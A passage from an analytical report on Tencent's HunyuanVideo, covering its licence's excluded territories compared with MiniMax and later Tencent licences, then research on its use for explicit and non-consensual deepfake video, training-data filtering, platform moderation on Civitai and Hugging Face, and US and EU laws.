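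The most likely explanation is that Tencent was generally cautious about places where the rules for generative AI were strict or still changing. This explains the UK's exclusion better than any single law does, but it is vague enough to fit many other countries too.

### MiniMax's explanation

MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, later excluded the same three places, plus the United States, from the licence for its open-weight video model H3. Shinku quotes the definition of "Excluded Territories", which lists all four, in *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page. Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to AI models, quotes a clause that bans using, distributing or displaying H3's outputs outside the permitted territory. The wording is almost the same as that of Tencent's clause 5(c).

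Unlike Tencent, MiniMax explains its exclusions, in its *Q&A About License*. It attributes the American exclusion to its copyright litigation with major Hollywood studios. For the other three places, it cites changing regulation of AI-generated video, including rules on people's likenesses, copyright and content safety, but it does not point to a specific British or South Korean law.

MiniMax still offers H3 as an online service in all four places. It can block abusive requests on its own servers, but not when people run the weights themselves. MiniMax describes the exclusion as "not yet" and offers licences to applicants who commit to suitable safeguards. Tencent's licence has no such procedure for the places it excludes. One commenter on the page doubted that the restriction would stop individuals from downloading the model, and expected only companies to comply, to avoid the risk. That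 seems right, since a company has more to lose from a lawsuit than a hobbyist.

This is the best available evidence about Tencent's motives, because MiniMax chose the same three places for the same kind of model. The evidence is indirect, though, and MiniMax may have copied Tencent's list. Tencent's decision to allow use in the United States suggests that American copyright suits were not its main worry in 2024.

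### Tencent's later licences

Tencent kept the exclusion for HunyuanVideo 1.5. The new licence, dated 21 November 2025, repeated the definition of the Territory, the 100-million-user limit, the ban on outputs outside the Territory and the acceptable-use list (Tencent, 2025). The main addition requires anyone who offers a service based on the model to tell users who provides the service and that Tencent has not endorsed it.

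Tencent also set "extra_gated_eu_disallowed" to "true" in the model card for version 1.5. The name suggests a block on access from the EU. The card has no equivalent setting for the UK or South Korea, where the exclusion would depend on people reading the licence and obeying it.

Tencent changed its licensing in 2026, at least for language models. In April it released an early version of its model Hy3 under its own community licence, according to Tencent's *Hy3 preview*. On 6 July, Tencent (2026) released the finished Hy3 under Apache 2.0 and invited developers worldwide to download and use it. Apache 2.0 has no regional exclusions, user limit or acceptable-use list, and Tencent cannot withdraw it from people who keep to its terms.

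Tencent did not explain the change in its announcement. Complaints from developers may have played a part, since a user in the EU thanked the company on Hy3's Hugging Face page for listening to feedback and removing the block. Tencent also had commercial reasons to drop the exclusion. When Tencent (2026) later widened international access to Hy3, it named a South Korean e-commerce company, Cafe24, as a partner and mentioned its own operations in Europe.

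The timing counts against the idea that the laws alone kept Tencent out. By July 2026 South Korea's law was in force and the EU's duties for new general-purpose models had applied for almost a year, so Tencent should have had more reason to stay out than in 2024. Perhaps it was worried mainly about not knowing what the rules would require, and by 2026 it knew more.

Another possibility is that Tencent sees video as riskier than text. In its own explanation, MiniMax describes the rules for video models as more complex and faster-changing than those for text or code. Tencent's next large release, Hy4, fits the same pattern. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that Tencent published the weights under Apache 2.0 on 20 November 2026. Hy4 can interpret images and video, but Tencent did not release it as a video generator.

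## Sexual fine-tunes on Civitai and the deepfake problem

Hobbyists fine-tuned HunyuanVideo for many purposes, including pornography. They shared much of their work on Civitai, a website where users publish image and video models, LoRAs and the clips they make with them. Some people also used the model to make sexual videos of real people without their consent.

Explicit (NSFW) content includes any sexual image or clip, even if everyone in it is an invented adult. A LoRA of a real person teaches a model what that person looks like, and people can use it for satire as well as pornography. Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual images or videos of a real person made or shared without their consent. Most published figures are counts of explicit content or LoRAs, because researchers can find those by searching public websites. Nobody seems to have counted the non-consensual clips made with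 HunyuanVideo.

### The first three months

Civitai already had a great deal of sexual material when HunyuanVideo came out. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, examined more than 40 million images from the site and found that the NSFW share rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024, the month of HunyuanVideo's release. Civitai's NSFW label also covers revealing clothing and violence, so the share of pornography was lower.

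Civitai also hosted many models that imitate real people. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 models with the tag "Celebrity" on the site, with nearly 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Of about 2,100 models of real people that they labelled by hand, 96% depicted women. These were all image models, so the figures show how common such models were when HunyuanVideo arrived, but not how many people went on to make videos. Fewer than 1% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "nude" or "nsfw". That probably understates how many were meant for pornography, because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid those tags.

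By late February 2025, less than three months after its release, HunyuanVideo was popular in a group that shares non-consensual sexual imagery, according to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*. One member welcomed Alibaba's Wan 2.1, released that month, as better than HunyuanVideo at complicated movement. Separately, the article reported that pornography hobbyists had adopted Wan within about 24 hours and had already shared dozens of clips.

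This evidence concerns one community and includes no count for HunyuanVideo, so it is little help in estimating the scale of misuse. But it is direct evidence of non-consensual use, which the larger studies do not measure. It also suggests that these users switched models quickly when a better one came out.

### One photograph instead of a LoRA

Until March 2025, Tencent's own version of HunyuanVideo worked only from text. A written prompt can't give the model a private individual's face, so someone who wanted a clip of a particular person would usually have needed a LoRA trained on pictures of that person. Hawkins and colleagues found that people had trained such LoRAs for image models on as few as 20 pictures. If the maker shared the file, the operators of the hosting website could find and delete it.

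Image-to-video, which uses a still picture as the first frame, makes a LoRA of the person unnecessary. 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* found that a single image was now enough to make a short sexual video of somebody. This puts people with only a few pictures online at risk, and it leaves no LoRA of them for a website to remove. The model's training still determines what the video can show.

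404 Media reported that most of these videos came from commercial online services, where users needed only a picture and a prompt, rather than from downloadable models. Other people used free tools that took more skill and relied on technology from some of the biggest tech companies. Hany Farid, a specialist in synthetic media at the University of California, Berkeley, told the site that the makers of video generators should filter both prompts and finished clips.

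People who run downloaded weights can switch such filters off, and a company that runs its own service can fail to use them well. In January 2026, people used Grok, the closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make as many as 7,751 sexualised images in an hour, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

### HunyuanVideo's share of explicit content

Kamachee and colleagues also tried to measure which open-weight video models people use most for explicit content. They chose ten model families with more than 10,000 downloads each in a month on Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models, as of October 2025. They searched for the models' names in three ordinary and three NSFW sections of Reddit, on Civitai, and on an archive of Civitai's models. On Civitai and the archive, they ran each search with the NSFW filter off and then on, and took the difference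 as the number of NSFW results. To count NSFW videos on Civitai, they used three explicit search words.

For each model, they then calculated its share of all the ordinary results and its share of all the NSFW results. If the ratio of the NSFW share to the ordinary share is above 1, the model appears more often in NSFW results than its general popularity would suggest.

| What they counted | HunyuanVideo, ordinary | HunyuanVideo, NSFW | HunyuanVideo, ratio | Wan 2.x, NSFW | Wan 2.x, ratio |
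|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results on Reddit | 8.7% | 6.0% | 0.70 | 40.1% | 2.54 |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | 23.7% | 15.9% | 0.67 | 62.0% | 1.50 |
| Videos on Civitai | 3.3% | 4.9% | 1.48 | 94.1% | 1.04 |

Kamachee and colleagues list HunyuanVideo among four models that people use disproportionately for NSFW content, but only the count of Civitai videos supports this. On Reddit and among the models, HunyuanVideo's share of NSFW results was smaller than its share of ordinary ones. The three ratios of NSFW share to ordinary share average about 0.95, roughly what one would expect if people who make pornography had no special preference for HunyuanVideo.

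The video count is also the narrowest, covering only four models. Wan accounted for 94% of the NSFW videos and 91% of the ordinary ones, so a small change in the other three models' numbers could shift their ratios a lot.

Still, HunyuanVideo had the second-largest share of NSFW models, after Wan, because it had many models overall. Its share of NSFW videos was much smaller. Perhaps hobbyists made many LoRAs for it early in 2025 and then moved to Wan, but the study counted everything in one period that autumn, so it can't show a change over time.

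These numbers all count search results, which are only a rough proxy for use. A Reddit post, for example, can mention a model without including a clip. One search term for HunyuanVideo was just "Hunyuan", a name Tencent also gives its image generators and language models. That may have inflated HunyuanVideo's numbers, perhaps more for ordinary results than for NSFW ones.

The study also uses explicit content as a proxy for non-consensual imagery. For ethical and legal reasons, Kamachee and colleagues did not search for non-consensual material, and they assumed that models popular for NSFW content are also popular for deepfakes. They acknowledge that cartoon pornography could weaken the link, though they did not find that any of the ten models was used disproportionately for it. A larger problem is that realistic clips of invented adults count the same as clips of real people. The proxy may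 be good enough for a rough ranking of models, but it doesn't measure how many non-consensual videos people made with HunyuanVideo.

### Safeguards and the case for filtering

Neither of Tencent's technical reports describes a filter for sexual content in the training videos. Kamachee and colleagues searched the first report for protections against non-consensual imagery, including filtering the training data, later training to suppress sexual output, tests for misuse and a gradual release, and found no mention of any. They say the licence briefly mentions non-consensual imagery, but its list of banned uses does not name it.

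This doesn't prove that Tencent had no filter. Kamachee and colleagues read only English-language reports, and companies don't always describe everything they do. The researchers wrote to all ten developers, but only the makers of CogVideoX replied. A reported filter also doesn't guarantee that people won't use a model for NSFW videos. Alibaba reported, without giving details, that it had scored all of Wan's training data for NSFW content and filtered it, but Wan still became the most popular of the ten models for such videos.

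The best evidence that filtering can work comes from an image generator. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022 after removing adult content from its training data, which it had not done effectively for the 1.x versions. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for images with three explicit terms. They got at least 179,345 results for the 1.x versions, about 1,400 times as many as the 128 for the 2.x versions. There were also 37,075 NSFW models based on 1.x and 186 based on 2.x.

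These differences exaggerate the effect of the filter, because Stable Diffusion 2 was much less popular for everything. There were 0.49 NSFW models for every ordinary one for 1.x, and 0.20 for 2.x. These ratios imply that 1.x had about 80 times as many ordinary models as 2.x. Relative to ordinary models, NSFW models fell by a factor of about 2.4, rather than the factor of 199 in the raw counts.

However, the filter itself may have made the model unpopular. One Reddit user quoted in the study wrote that people had abandoned Stable Diffusion 2 because it could not make NSFW content, while another also complained about its results for celebrities and artists. If the filter did drive people away, it caused part of the raw difference, and companies that want hobbyists to build on their models have a commercial reason not to filter.

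People can still fine-tune a model on explicit content after its training data has been filtered, and LoRAs let them do so with fairly little computing power. But they then have to add an ability that an unfiltered model may already have. Developers can also train a finished model to forget sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues describe a method for image models that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on such content. They consider most existing methods brittle, though, and research on video models is less advanced.

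Kamachee and colleagues reject the common objection that one company's filter achieves little when unfiltered models are already available. They argue that extra effort deters many people, even if it doesn't stop the most determined, and that many of those who make non-consensual imagery are teenagers. They draw a comparison with online piracy, citing research that removing links to pirated works from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. They also argue that early releases shape what users expect and what other developers build, so a careless early release can have lasting effects.

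The piracy comparison is only partly convincing. People usually find pirated films through search engines, but a filter in one video model doesn't hide the others. The rapid adoption of Wan suggests that committed hobbyists would switch models. The reply is stronger for casual users and early releases, particularly Tencent's in December 2024, when users had no equally strong open alternative. A filter then might have delayed some of the misuse, though probably only until the next strong model came out.

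### What the websites did

When Wan was released, Civitai allowed LoRAs of real people and LoRAs for pornography but banned non-consensual pornography. 404 Media pointed out that users could download both kinds of LoRA and make such material elsewhere.

Civitai changed its rules under pressure from payment companies. It first stopped users from earning money from content that showed real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*. In May 2025 it banned models designed to reproduce real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the company also cited new AI rules in the United States and Europe. The ban applies to Civitai's users and covers any LoRA of a real person, even one that nobody uses for sexual content. Civitai continued to host explicit LoRAs that don't depict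 a particular person.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models under the new policy, but users had already begun to copy them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, often under meaningless names, and had built a separate website to help people find them. These were image models, so the count doesn't show how many HunyuanVideo LoRAs were copied. The ban probably still made most of the deleted models harder to find, since the copies amounted to about a tenth of them.

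Hugging Face's policy bans sexual content made without explicit consent. 404 Media found nothing in it that expressly forbids a model of a real person. Hawkins and colleagues quote a broader rule against content published without the consent of the people it represents, and think such models probably break it. Hugging Face enforced its rules inconsistently. In July 2025 the news site Transformer sent the company links to models it considered clear violations. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the company removed some but left others, including a video model, and did not ban the main uploaders.

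Rules about LoRAs of real people also do little to stop deepfakes made with image-to-video, because the user can start from a photograph on their own computer without uploading or downloading a file that depicts the victim.

### What the laws require

The US Take It Down Act applies to people who publish non-consensual intimate imagery and to platforms that host it. The president signed it on 19 May 2025, and its criminal ban on knowingly publishing such images, real or synthetic, took effect immediately, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*. The ban therefore does not apply to someone who makes a clip and shows it to nobody.

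Platforms had another year to prepare, and since 19 May 2026 they have had to remove an intimate image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty and wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit and X, to remind them of it. Civitai and Hugging Face were not among the 15.

The law covers services that mainly host users' content and those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate imagery, according to the National Law Review. Civitai's galleries of user-made clips probably qualify. But the removal duty covers images and videos. A LoRA is a file of numbers that doesn't show anyone, so a victim probably could not use the law to have one taken down. The duty also doesn't require Tencent to change or withdraw its model.

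Some laws apply to developers. An Arkansas law from April 2025, quoted by Kamachee and colleagues, lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of image-generation technology used to make a deepfake if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. A court might have to decide whether "image-generation technology" includes video generators.

The EU's new ban applies to developers as well as some users. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate imagery of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It does not forbid explicit clips of invented adults, or a LoRA of a real person simply because it reproduces their face.

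*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban's conditions. A provider (whoever puts the system on the EU market) breaks the ban if the system is intended for making such material, or if it lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly make the material without "significant technical modification". A deployer (someone who uses the system) breaks the ban only by using it for that purpose. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms.

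It's uncertain whether the ban applies to Tencent, whose licence excludes the EU. The ban concerns AI systems, and a regulator would have to decide whether a set of downloadable weights is one. If the model needs an explicit LoRA to produce the banned material, the regulator would also have to decide whether adding the LoRA counts as a significant technical modification.

The AI Act's exception for open-source systems does not cover practices that the Act prohibits, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The European Union lists cleaning the training data as a safeguard providers could use, so Tencent's silence about filtering its data could become a legal problem if the ban applies.

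The ban may not bind someone who makes a clip at home, because the AI Act exempts people from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. National criminal law may still apply. A company that builds a nudification app on HunyuanVideo and sells it in the EU has no such exemption, wherever it got the weights.
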